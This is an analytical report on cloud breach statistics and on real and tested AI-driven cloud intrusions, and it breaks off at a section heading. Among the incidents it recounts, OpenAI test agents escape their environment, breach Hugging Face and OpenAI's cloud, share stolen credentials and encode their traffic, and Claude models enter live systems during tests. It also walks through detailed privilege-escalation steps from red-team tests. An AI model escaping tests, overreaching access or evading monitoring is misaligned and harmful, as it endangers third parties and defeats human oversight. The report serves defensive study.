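To find out whether a weakness raises the risk, researchers have to compare victims with everyone else. Let p be the share of all organizations that have the weakness, and q the share among those that suffered a break-in. Organizations with the weakness are then

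q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

times as likely to suffer a break-in as organizations without it. Tenable found neglected keys with high permissions in 65% of organizations. If 65% of victims also had such keys, the ratio would be 1 and the keys would predict nothing. If 80% of victims had them, the ratio would be about 2.2. Vendors publish many estimates of p, but estimates of q are hard to find.

Even a high ratio wouldn't prove that the keys caused the break-ins, because companies that neglect their keys may also neglect patching. An investigator can call a weakness a cause only by showing that the break-in would have failed, or done less harm, without it. One break-in can have several such causes.

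Alerts are even weaker evidence of how break-ins start, because software that looks for over-privileged accounts will raise alerts about them even if nobody breaks in. In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, Chuvakin quotes a Google finding that over-privileged service accounts were behind 46.4% of security alerts, and treats it as a clear case of cause and effect.

### Two samples in one report

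Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) contains both of the conflicting figures. "H1 2026" refers to when Google published the report, in March 2026, but the data is from July to December 2025. Datadog mistakenly dates the 44.5% figure to the first half of 2026.

One sample covers incidents on Google's own cloud. Google Cloud had also published figures on such incidents for the previous six months. The other sample covers cases handled by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients.

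| How the intruder got in | Google Cloud, January–June 2025 | Google Cloud, July–December 2025 | Mandiant cases, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 2.9% | 44.5% | 2% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% | Counted under identity |
| Identity problem of any kind | Not a category | Not a category | 83% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% | 7% |
| Exposed interface | 11.8% | 4.9% | Not a category |
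| Other (first column: the remainder) | 8.8% | 2.5% | 8% |

The flaws in the Google Cloud sample were in programs that customers ran on rented machines, not in Google's own systems. The intruders ranged from spies to criminals who wanted computing power for mining cryptocurrency. Mandiant's cases cover all the major clouds and software that companies use over the internet, such as the customer database Salesforce. Salesforce customers have no server to patch, so thieves usually go after logins. Companies are also more likely to call in investigators over a stolen customer database than over a mining program on a test machine. Both differences probably raise identity's share of Mandiant's cases.

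Mandiant's "identity" category is also very broad. The 83% breaks down as follows:

- phishing, 31%, more than half of it by phone;
- access through a compromised supplier or other third party, 21%;
- stolen credentials, 21%;
- malicious insiders, 7%;
- hijacked software packages, 3%.

Many of these aren't misconfigurations. A help-desk worker who resets a password for a convincing caller has made a mistake but hasn't misconfigured the cloud. A North Korean who gets a job under a false name, another of Mandiant's examples, signs in with credentials that the company issued. The 21% for stolen credentials is the closest match to the neglected keys that vendors count. In one of those cases, intruders broke in in late 2025 using AWS access keys that had probably leaked in 2022.

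Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports these figures differently. It credits Google with finding that identity is the way in for more than 70% of cloud attacks and a factor in roughly 83%. Google's report gives 83% as the figure for identity as the way in, and has no separate figure of over 70% for entry. The closest number is 73%, the share of Mandiant's cases in which intruders went after data, which the article may have mistaken for a figure about how they got in.

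For Google Cloud, weak credentials and misconfigurations together made up 76.5% of entries in the first half of 2025 and 48.2% in the second. Stolen credentials and misconfigurations made up 28% in Mandiant's cases, but that figure isn't comparable because it excludes phishing, some of which would have failed if the victims had required a stronger second factor.

### One incident or thirty-six

The share of break-ins that started with a software flaw rose from 2.9% to 44.5% within six months. Google Cloud says this was the first time flaws had overtaken credentials since the series of reports began in 2021. It suggests that its safer default settings and better protection of credentials may have pushed attackers towards flaws.

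Google doesn't publish the number of incidents, but the percentages offer a clue. The smallest sample that fits all the figures for the first half of 2025 is 34 incidents, and for the second half it is 81. If those are the real totals, the counts changed like this:

| Way in | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1 | 36 |
| Weak or missing credentials | 16 | 22 |
| Misconfiguration | 10 | 17 |

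On these numbers, break-ins through credentials and misconfigurations increased even though their share fell. That would count against the idea that safer defaults were preventing these older kinds of break-in. But the percentages would also fit larger samples, and Google may simply have analysed more incidents in the second half. Google warns that the data covers only part of what it observed and may not represent all customers.

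One or two widely exploited flaws can also dominate the figures for a six-month period. Google names React2Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for building websites, and says intruders were installing cryptocurrency-mining programs within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Chuvakin, who contributed to the report, writes in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) that some readers may credit AI with finding more flaws, but "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

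### From four serious flaws to sixteen

The number of known flaws has since grown quickly. Datadog reports that the median cloud service had four open flaws rated high or critical in February 2026 and 16 in November. Much of the rise came after May, as researchers and vendors used new AI models to find flaws. Datadog counted flaws in the third-party libraries its customers' applications use, but not mistakes in the customers' own code.

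The count includes only reported flaws, so a defect that had been in a library for ten years would be missing from the February figure if nobody reported it until July. Applications may therefore contain no more defects than before. They can still be in more danger, because attackers can find and use a published flaw more easily, and Google's 48-hour example shows how little time a company may have to install a patch.

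Datadog treats the rise as proof that real-world risk increased, but it counted flaws rather than break-ins. It also cites Google's 44.5% figure alongside the rise, although Google collected that data before the rise began.

Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) offers better evidence. Among ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026 where investigators could tell how the attack began, 28% began with an exploited external service, up from 14%. The timing fits the growth in known flaws. But these cases aren't specific to the cloud, and the remaining 72% began in some other way.

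While some sources see intruders increasingly exploiting flaws, THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has traced a shift over several years from conventional intrusions to attacks on trusted identities, cloud services, AI systems and software dependencies. Both trends could be real, since a ransomware gang attacking office servers and a thief after a cloud database need different things.

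### Does the flaw or the role decide the damage?

One way to reconcile the evidence is that software flaws now let intruders in, while permissions determine how much harm they can do. The 2019 break-in at Capital One fits this explanation well. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, the intruder sent commands through a badly configured firewall to a server and got back the credentials of a role. The role could read the bank's storage, and the complaint mentions a list of more than 700 folders or buckets. Capital One told investigators that the role did not normally list buckets.

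The intruder needed both the server's weakness and the broad role to reach Capital One's roughly 106 million customer records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud.

The case also shows how much a statistic depends on who classifies the incidents. The FBI called the first step a firewall misconfiguration, but security researchers usually describe it as server-side request forgery, which is a software flaw. The intruder then used stolen credentials. An analyst could therefore reasonably put Capital One in any of the three largest Google Cloud categories.

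In a 2025 case that Google Cloud describes in detail, permissions made an even bigger difference:

1. A developer's code editor installed a hijacked npm package, which stole a token for the company's GitHub account.
2. The intruders used the token to explore the company's code and found the credentials of a service account.
3. The company's build pipeline used keyless sign-in to reach AWS. The intruders abused this connection to get temporary credentials for the pipeline's role.
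4. The role had permission to create other roles, so they created one with full administrator permissions.

All this took less than 72 hours. The intruders copied files from storage buckets, destroyed live machines and databases, and made the company's private code public. Google believes that removing the pipeline role's permanent permission to create administrators would have greatly delayed or stopped them. The company had followed the usual advice to replace stored keys with keyless sign-in, but this gave little protection because the role behind it was so powerful.

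The online edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a theft that Google attributes, with moderate confidence, to North Korea. The intruders tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency organization into opening a malicious file, then moved from the developer's computer into the organization's cloud, where they obtained a token for a pipeline account with high privileges. They later found a database password in a program's settings and used it to reset the passwords and second factors of valuable customer accounts, then withdrew several million dollars.

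These cases support the claim about damage better than the claim about entry. Only Capital One's break-in began with anything like a flaw in the victim's own systems; the other two began with a hijacked package and a trick. Google also chose which of its cases to describe in detail, and a break-in contained by a narrow role would have been less interesting to describe. To test the claim about damage properly, researchers would need to compare the losses of victims with broad and narrow roles after similar break-ins.

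Trimming permissions may also leave a dangerous combination in place, as with Maya's route to the payroll files. Expert Insights describes a test in which Skyhawk Security's software took over an unnamed company's AWS organization by combining permissions that were each legitimate. Skyhawk says the company had already cut its permissions to what it needed. No outside party has verified this, and Skyhawk was testing its own product.

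### Snowflake and the missing second factor

The 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, a cloud database service, don't fit the argument. In June 2024, Mandiant reported that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organizations that might have been exposed. It traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials. Malware had collected many of the passwords from people's computers, some as early as 2020, and they still worked.

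The affected accounts had no second factor, and the customers had not limited sign-ins to trusted networks, so the thieves did not need a software flaw in Snowflake. In July 2024, AT&T told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that intruders had copied records of calls and texts from nearly all its wireless customers, mostly covering six months of 2022.

The intruders may not have needed excess permissions either. An analyst who studies a company's phone traffic needs access to the call records, so an account with only the permissions that job requires could still expose them all. Requiring a second login factor would probably have stopped most of these thefts. Replacing old passwords would also have helped, since credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the intruders used had been exposed before.

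### What victims blame

Surveys give a different ranking because they ask a different question. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* (2025), organizations that had suffered a cloud breach named its causes:

- misconfigured services or infrastructure, 33%;
- excessive permissions, 31%;
- inconsistent access controls, 27%;
- weak identity hygiene, which includes old keys and missing second factors, 27%.

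These add up to 118%, so respondents could evidently give more than one answer. That makes the survey better than Google's tables at recording cases like Capital One's, in which several weaknesses contributed to the breach. The 33% for misconfiguration also doesn't contradict Mandiant's 7%. A company could say that a misconfiguration contributed to a breach, while Mandiant counted the same breach as phishing because that was how the intruder got in.

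The answers are only as accurate as the respondents' knowledge of what happened. Some will have had a full investigation, but others may have guessed or blamed whatever their security software had been warning them about. Excessive permissions are especially easy to blame because investigators can find them in nearly any account.

The Alliance gives the 2023 theft of data on about 3.5 million people from Oregon's transportation department as an example of an identity-related breach, and blames accounts with too many permissions. But the theft was part of a campaign that exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, so Google's method would count it under software flaws.

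### Where are the open buckets?

None of these sources gives the number of incidents that began with a public storage bucket. Google doesn't break down its 21% for misconfiguration. Mandiant's 7% includes credentials that intruders found through poorly secured programming interfaces, code repositories and other exposed systems, but Google's examples don't include a public bucket.

Public buckets can still cause harm, but data on break-ins will tend to miss it. Somebody who downloads files from a public bucket hasn't broken into anything, and the owner may never notice. If a researcher reports the exposure, the owner can close the bucket without hiring Mandiant. Scans can count the exposed files, but they can't show who has copied them.

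Employees can misuse storage permissions too. Google Cloud describes a study of 1,002 malicious insider cases from US legal documents, and 909 of those cases involved taking data. Some insiders used access lists that were wrong or too broad, while others changed the lists so that they could download files from outside the company, even after leaving it. Google doesn't say how many cases involved each method.

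### Tests by government

Government testers don't sell cloud security products, so their findings are a useful check on vendors' claims. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a roughly three-month test at a US critical infrastructure organization. The testers first sent phishing emails to 13 people but failed to get in. They then found an old, unpatched web server with a hidden control page that an earlier tester had probably left behind.

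The account running the web server had more rights than it needed, which let the testers take over the machine. From there they could read a badly configured file store that held hundreds of users' home folders. They found 61 private keys there, including keys to two accounts that controlled hundreds of servers, and a working password for the organization's Windows network. They controlled the organization's Active Directory about two weeks after getting in.

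The testers got in through a software flaw, and permissions and unprotected keys determined how far they got. The Capital One case followed the same pattern, but this test took place on the organization's own servers. CISA describes no attack on a cloud account, and its only finding about a cloud service is a Microsoft 365 setting that let outsiders check whether an email address was real. The test is therefore good evidence that these weaknesses combine in practice, but not that they do so in the cloud.

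In work published in 2024, the inspector general of the US Department of the Interior put fake personal data in the department's cloud and tried to copy it out using well-known methods. The testers ran more than 100 tests in a week, and the department neither blocked nor detected any of them. An intruder who had reached real records could presumably have taken them just as easily. But the testers started from a machine inside the department's cloud, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get in.

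## What have AI-driven attackers done in real clouds?

Since November 2025, investigators have published accounts of several cloud break-ins in which AI did some or nearly all of the work. The intruders mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as leaked keys and roles with too many permissions. The cases differ in how much a person directed the attack and in how strong the evidence is that AI took part.

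### A key in a public bucket

On 28 November 2025, Sysdig observed an intruder go from a leaked key to full control of an AWS account in about eight minutes. Sysdig's Brucato and Clark (2026) describe the attack in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

The intruder found working access keys in public buckets. The buckets held documents for the victim's AI models to consult, and they had names typical of AI tools, which the intruder was searching for. Brucato and Clark call the keys test credentials, but they worked in the real account. They belonged to a user who could look through many of the account's services and edit programs on Lambda. The attack continued as follows:

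1. The intruder listed the account's users and roles, then tried to take on several roles with names that suggested administrator rights. AWS refused.
2. They replaced the code of an existing Lambda program. The program ran with an administrator's role, so the new code could create access keys for other users.
3. The first user they targeted had "admin" in its name but no administrator permissions. They rewrote the code, and by the third version they had a key for a real administrator.

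This is the same as Maya's route to the payroll files, except that it ends with a more powerful role. Brucato and Clark think the victim created the original user to run AI tasks through Lambda programs. If so, the user may have needed permission to edit code. The program's role looks easier to restrict. Its name suggests it was for setting up cloud machines, which shouldn't require permission to create keys for administrators.

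Sysdig counts 19 identities in the attack, but 14 of those were sessions under six roles, and the other five were users. The intruder took over four existing users, mostly or entirely by creating new keys for them, and added a fifth with administrator rights. The victim therefore had at least 11 users and roles to check, and revoking the leaked key would have blocked only one of the intruder's ways in.

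With administrator access, the intruder copied stored secrets, logs, program code and files from private buckets. They also read the findings of IAM Access Analyzer, the AWS tool that reports unused permissions and resources open to outsiders. These findings are useful to an attacker if the customer hasn't acted on them. After checking that the account kept no record of AI prompts, the intruder ran nine AI models at the victim's expense. They also rented a machine for training AI models at about $33 an hour, then shut it down after five minutes for reasons Sysdig couldn't determine.

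The best evidence that AI took part comes from the intruder's mistakes. The intruder tried to take on administrator roles in three accounts outside the victim's organization, two of them numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321. One of the intruder's scripts tried to download code from a GitHub project that doesn't exist. Language models often invent such details. The intruder also named one session "claude-session" and very quickly wrote tidy code with thorough error handling.

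A careless person could have copied the account numbers from sample code, but the imaginary GitHub project is harder to explain that way. Together, the clues make it likely that a language model wrote the scripts. It is less clear who made the decisions. Brucato and Clark suggest that AI helped to make them during the attack, but a person may have approved each step, and comments in Serbian hint at where that person came from. The attack's speed doesn't prove that AI made the decisions, because this way of gaining permissions was already public and a practised intruder could have had most of the code ready.

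The intruder switched internet addresses with every request, which defeats alarms that look for many requests from one place. A rule that accepted the leaked key only from the victim's own networks would still have blocked every request.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had told them to. The agents were OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability. They escaped the test environment and searched for material that might help them pass. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards for the test.

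The evidence that AI was responsible is much stronger here than in Sysdig's case, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to the break-in. Before then, Hugging Face had recognized the attacker as an AI agent from its behaviour. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, lists some of the signs, such as repeating actions that had already worked and following a skilled step with a malformed command.

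Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Not all of them took place in Hugging Face's cloud, since the 3,779 actions on the first day went into escaping from OpenAI and setting up a way to send commands. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute.

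According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, though early reports described a single agent. The agents shared credentials and methods through a message board they improvised, so once one agent found a key, others could use it.

#### From one server to the cloud

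On 10 July, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day, an agent published a dataset designed to exploit a flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets. The Hugging Face server that opened it returned some of its local files, including settings that contained credentials. OpenAI reports that this gave the agents a working pair of credentials for a storage bucket. A second flaw then let them run commands on the server.

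The agents obtained more credentials from the metadata service. Elastic describes earlier attempts to make a Hugging Face server fetch credentials from this service, using the same kind of request forgery as in AWS's web application example. Those attempts failed because Hugging Face allowed its dataset software to contact only approved addresses. Once the agents could run commands on the machine itself, they could query the metadata service directly, which the list of approved addresses did not prevent, and obtain temporary credentials for the machine's role.

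Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents also began using temporary credentials from outside Hugging Face's network at 17:33 UTC on 11 July, to map private networks, clusters and other resources. A rule tying the credentials to the machine they belonged to should have blocked these requests.

#### From the cloud to the clusters

Hugging Face runs many of its programs with Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes has its own identities, roles and permissions, so a company that uses it in the cloud has to configure both these and the cloud provider's. An intruder may be able to use credentials from one system to get into the other.

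The machine's credentials let the agents sign in to the cluster as that machine, but this alone gave them little access. One GPT-5.6 agent could see details of its own machine and container, but the cluster refused its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets because the permissions were narrow.

Other agents obtained tokens for a more powerful identity, a storage program whose role let it create containers anywhere in the cluster (Breached.company, 2026). They used the tokens to create a container with access to its host machine's entire disk. Hugging Face had no rule against such containers, so the agents gained full control of the machine. They then set up containers on 11 machines and made the containers restart automatically, so that deleting one wouldn't remove the agents.

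They then read a single stored secret containing 136 keys. One key gave access to Hugging Face's private company network. Another was the credential for a service that connects staff to the company's clusters, and several clusters shared it. Because of a configuration error, this credential belonged to a group with unrestricted permissions. Anzenna reports that the agents used it to gain administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

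OpenAI gives a narrower account, with administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged container in another. However, it also writes that the agents gained administrative and machine-level access across "multiple Hugging Face clusters". The accounts may differ mainly in what they count as administrator access. OpenAI says the agents gained this wider access less than 13 hours after running the first commands in one container.

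The agents also obtained a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With it, they could make valid tokens themselves, much as the SolarWinds intruders did with stolen signing keys.

#### What held, and what didn't

Despite their broad access, the agents took little. According to noze, the only customer content they reached was five datasets of challenges and solutions from hacking tests. They also read an internal database but didn't change it. Breached.company reports that they sent every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which checks whether the cloud would allow an action without carrying it out. The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for help with a test, and a criminal with the same access could have done far more.

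Some controls did work. The agents tried to reach Hugging Face's main production database, but network rules blocked them. They changed a private code repository and opened a request to merge the change, but nobody merged it and it never reached live systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with connecting separate warning signs and flagging the attack. But the system gave the combined alert too low a priority, and Anzenna reports that the alert never paged anyone. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

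The agents had also encoded their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. Relying on the first search might have left most of the stolen credentials active.

noze concludes that identities mattered more than software flaws in this attack. That is fair for the later stages, but the agents needed the flaws in dataset processing to run commands at Hugging Face at all, so the attack followed the same pattern as the one on Capital One. Hugging Face has closed the flaws and now blocks containers from reaching the metadata service.

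### The same weaknesses at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud. On 19 July, they took over a machine through a recently published Linux flaw. They then got credentials from the metadata service, exploited service accounts with too many permissions, and became administrators of a cluster, according to an OpenAI conference talk quoted by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

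They also obtained tokens for the cloud systems OpenAI uses to manage identities and secrets. They used their access to create new connections from the internet, which may have exposed some internal systems. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

In another test run that day, agents based on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in readable storage. The key still worked, so the new agents could make themselves administrators of an internal server without repeating the original attack.

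OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual requests involving identities, and the alert led investigators to the agents six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. People had designed the tests and turned off some safeguards, but nobody was supervising the agents closely enough to stop them.

The incident prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, Anthropic found that three Claude models had entered three organizations' live systems during badly configured security tests, sometimes by methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Any kind of system can have weak passwords, so these cases add little evidence about clouds specifically.

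### Two attacks for money

In the ransomware attack described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, a person set the goals and made the important decisions, while AI agents carried out the work, shared their results and adjusted their plans. Unit 42 also says the agents breached the network "autonomously", which seems to refer to individual tasks rather than the whole operation.

The attacker got in through a programming interface the company had exposed to the internet. Agents mapped the internal systems and searched the company's code, where they found passwords and tokens. These gave the attacker access to the system where the company stored its other secrets, including credentials with full administrator rights. The attacker then misused an application connected to the company's code to obtain cloud access keys, and used them to run the company's AI models for further stages of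 the attack.

The attacker tried to add backdoors to the files that define the company's cloud resources, but rules protecting the code rejected the changes. Unit 42 recommends requiring several people to review such changes. The attacker still created other ways to return, including through cloud identities and small cloud programs.

The attack took less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that several teams of human testers would normally need about two weeks for a similar result. It based this on expert judgment, not a direct comparison, and doesn't say whether the teams would work around the clock. The AI-assisted attack would be about eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour workdays, and more than 30 times as fast if it means 14 full days.

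Unit 42 has several kinds of evidence that the attacker used AI. The attacker made parallel requests to several models, used structured text files to pass information between agents, and had scripts that looked AI-generated. The agents also left an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses. During ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used advanced AI models. A criminal negotiating a ransom has reasons to exaggerate, but the files support the claim.

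The security company Sygnia investigated another attack by one person, this time on a large AWS environment. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that weaknesses in an internet-facing application gave the attacker an AWS access key. Over about 72 hours, the attacker used AI to help with four kinds of work at once:

- searching for more secrets, including some stored as plain text in buckets;
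- creating new users, keys and other ways to return;
- copying databases;
- disrupting services to show the victim what they could do.

The disruption included blocking access to buckets and reducing the capacity of some services to zero. Both are ordinary administrative actions, so the attacker needed permissions more than special malware. The victim also had gaps in its monitoring and incident preparation. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the extortion succeeded.

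The evidence that the attacker used AI is more circumstantial here. Elektrine's *Sygnia* mentions the attacker's scripts, structured reports and many parallel actions, but a skilled person with good automation could produce all three. Sygnia estimates that the attack would have taken weeks without AI, but nobody can rerun it to check this.

### Shorter reports from 2026

Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* also describes an intrusion that Elastic links to CyberStrikeAI. The intrusion involved eight AWS identities in four accounts and lasted 16 days, but the burst in the title averaged one request every 2.5 milliseconds. That is too fast for a language model to have considered each reply before sending the next request, so a program must have sent them as a batch. AI may have written the program or decided when to run it, but the burst itself is evidence only of automation.

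Google has found several intruders using the same kind of tool. In September 2026, it reported that the more advanced intruders were beginning to move from asking AI for help to using agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, describes recent intrusions in which attackers used agent frameworks to automate much of the work. ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Intruders can now use similar tools without building their own.

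Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that an AI agent attacked a decoy AWS had set up, a fake server offering tools for AI models. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the agent picked the tool that appeared to supply cloud credentials, and it had tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including mapping storage buckets and users, without a syntax error.

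A simple script could also have picked out a tool that mentioned credentials, so the first choice isn't strong evidence of intelligence. The longer sequence is more convincing. But AWS wanted the visitor to find the credentials, so the case shows what an agent tries to do with them, not how easily it could get them from a real company.

### Which cases become known

Companies that keep good logs are more likely to discover how an intruder got in and whether AI was involved. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions, partly because it recovered logs that the agents had left on another company's machine. A company with poor logs might notice only a ransom demand or a large cloud bill. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent organizations that can investigate an attack properly, although Sygnia's victim had serious gaps.

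Sysdig, Elastic, Unit 42 and Sygnia sell products or services for detecting or handling break-ins, and they decide which of their customers' cases to publish. An eight-minute attack is better advertising than one that failed because AWS kept denying the agent's requests. Failed attacks are also harder to notice, so these reports can't show how often narrow permissions stop AI agents.

Investigators often recognize AI by its mistakes, such as the invented account numbers in Sysdig's case. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, and its attacks could look like the work of a skilled person with good scripts. An intruder might also use AI only to write code on their own computer, leaving no clear trace in the victim's logs. Any count of AI-assisted attacks will therefore be incomplete.

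There may be many more cases than these detailed reports suggest. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days. But that figure counts adversaries, not successful break-ins, and isn't specific to the cloud, so it can't show what share of cloud attacks are AI-driven.

### The weaknesses each attack used

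Excess permissions and exposed long-lived credentials appear in most of the detailed cases. Only Sysdig's case clearly began with a public bucket. At Hugging Face, the agents found user credentials that had been left in a public dataset, a similar mistake in a different kind of storage.

None of these reports describes an intruder moving between Active Directory and Entra ID, as Storm-0501 did. In Sysdig's case, one hijacked user's name suggested a connection to Azure, but Brucato and Clark report no attack through it. This may be because several of the victims relied heavily on AWS or Kubernetes. Five cases are too few to suggest that AI agents would find hybrid identity especially difficult.

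| Case | Excess permissions | Public storage | Long-lived keys or similar secrets | Link between directories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Yes: a program with an administrator's role | Yes: buckets containing keys | Yes: the leaked access keys | Possible link to Azure, no reported use |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes: a storage program's role and a shared administrator credential | Similar: user credentials in a public dataset | Yes: user tokens, a network key and a signing key | None reported |
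| OpenAI's own cloud, July 2026 | Yes: service accounts | None reported | Yes: a stolen signing key that still worked | None reported |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | Unclear | None reported | Yes: tokens in code and cloud access keys | None reported |
| Sygnia's extortion case | Yes: gaps in cloud permissions | Secrets in buckets, but not known to be public | Yes: an AWS access key | Not known |

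## How do AI agents perform when tested in cloud environments?

Unlike reports of real intrusions, tests can show how often AI agents fail, because the researchers know where an agent started and how many times they ran it. Agents did well in nearly all the cloud tests below, but the researchers had usually planted the weaknesses, and none of the test reports describes a person trying to stop the agent during the attack.

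### The AI Security Institute's own cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2026, describes a two-week exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The exercise took place on a staging copy of the AWS platform that AISI's researchers use, and nobody had planted flaws in it. The copy is separate from the real platform and has the same defenses and monitoring, but no real data.

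AISI assumed that the attacker could already run commands on a developer's machine with an ordinary researcher's access. An insider would have this, and so would somebody who had taken over an employee's account. The attacker's goals were to gain greater permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. Staff tried several models in three ways:

- A model reviewed the platform's source code.
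- A model worked alone as an agent inside the staging copy.
- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods both uncovered a flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other users' programs and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers hadn't known about this path and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in usage fees. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

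Code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but the models assigned those ratings themselves. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than their ratings or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs that AISI had made on purpose, and safeguards elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. There is much less room for dispute when an agent has actually opened another user's files. Code review was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time.

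AISI ran two monitoring systems during the test. The basic commercial one flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced one, which scans the cloud account and has a sensor on each machine, flagged repeated attempts to take on credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't describe anyone acting on these alerts, so it's unclear whether a defender could have stopped the agent before the fifth step.

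AISI doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate for each model either. The £150 may be the cost of one lucky attempt, but the whole project cost under £1,000 in usage fees, so there were probably few expensive failures. One platform is a small sample, but apart from the real intrusions, this is the best public evidence that agents can find cloud weaknesses nobody planted for them.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organizations used AI to search their public code. In a month they made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. The study has limited relevance to cloud environments because nobody ran an agent in a live cloud account.

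One critical finding concerns a route that cloud intruders use. An outsider could run commands on a build machine, and perhaps take the secrets stored there, by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. Like AISI, the Centre found that agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. One team passed each project through six AI stages that challenged one another's conclusions, and a person still checked every line.

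### Zealot, and an environment weakened in advance

Unit 42 built an attack system called Zealot and ran it in an isolated Google Cloud environment that Unit 42 had deliberately misconfigured. Zealot started on a cloud machine inside that environment, and its one instruction was to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. Unit 42 mentions no defenders. It describes its framework as "reproducible", but the test would be hard to reproduce because Unit 42 doesn't name the models or give the number of runs.

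Zealot has a supervisor agent and three specialists, for networks, web applications and cloud services. The supervisor keeps a record of every machine, credential and resource found so far. Each specialist sees only its next instruction and reports back when it finds something. The attack went as follows:

1. The network agent scanned a connected private network and found a machine running a web application.
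2. The application agent found a request forgery flaw and used it to get the credentials of the machine's service account from the metadata service.
3. The cloud agent used these credentials to list the datasets and chose one labelled "production", but Google Cloud refused it access.
4. The cloud agent created a storage bucket and exported the data there. It couldn't read the bucket, so it gave itself a role that could.

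The last step is the simplest of Hu and Khurshid's five kinds of escalation. The refusal in step 3 did little to protect the data because the same service account could export it and change who could read the copy.

Unit 42 concludes that current models can carry out such attacks with "minimal human guidance", but a person sometimes had to step in when the agents got stuck in loops. The network agent would often examine one internet address exhaustively, although a human observer could see immediately that it was irrelevant. The agents also took some useful steps without being asked. For example, after taking over a machine, one added its own login keys so that it could return. This is a standard move for human intruders, and a model could easily have learned it from descriptions of their attacks, though Unit 42 sees it as a sign of "emergent intelligence".

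SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* dates Unit 42's post to 23 April 2026 and quotes two security executives who interpret the result differently. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 stresses that Zealot used known techniques against a "pre-weakened environment", with a clear objective and enough tools. Kevin Surace of TokenCore thinks the test shows that ordinary misconfigurations are now much riskier than most security teams assume.

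Unit 42 answers the first objection by saying that the weaknesses it planted exist in most clouds. That may be true of each weakness separately, but Zealot's attack required them to form a complete path from its first machine to the data. If an attack required four weaknesses, and each existed independently in half of all accounts, about 6% of accounts (0.5^4) would have all four. Real weaknesses tend to occur together, and a real account may offer several routes, so the true share of accounts with a complete path could be much higher. The Zealot test can't be used to estimate that share, because Unit 42 made sure that a path existed.

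### Skyhawk's claim about a production account

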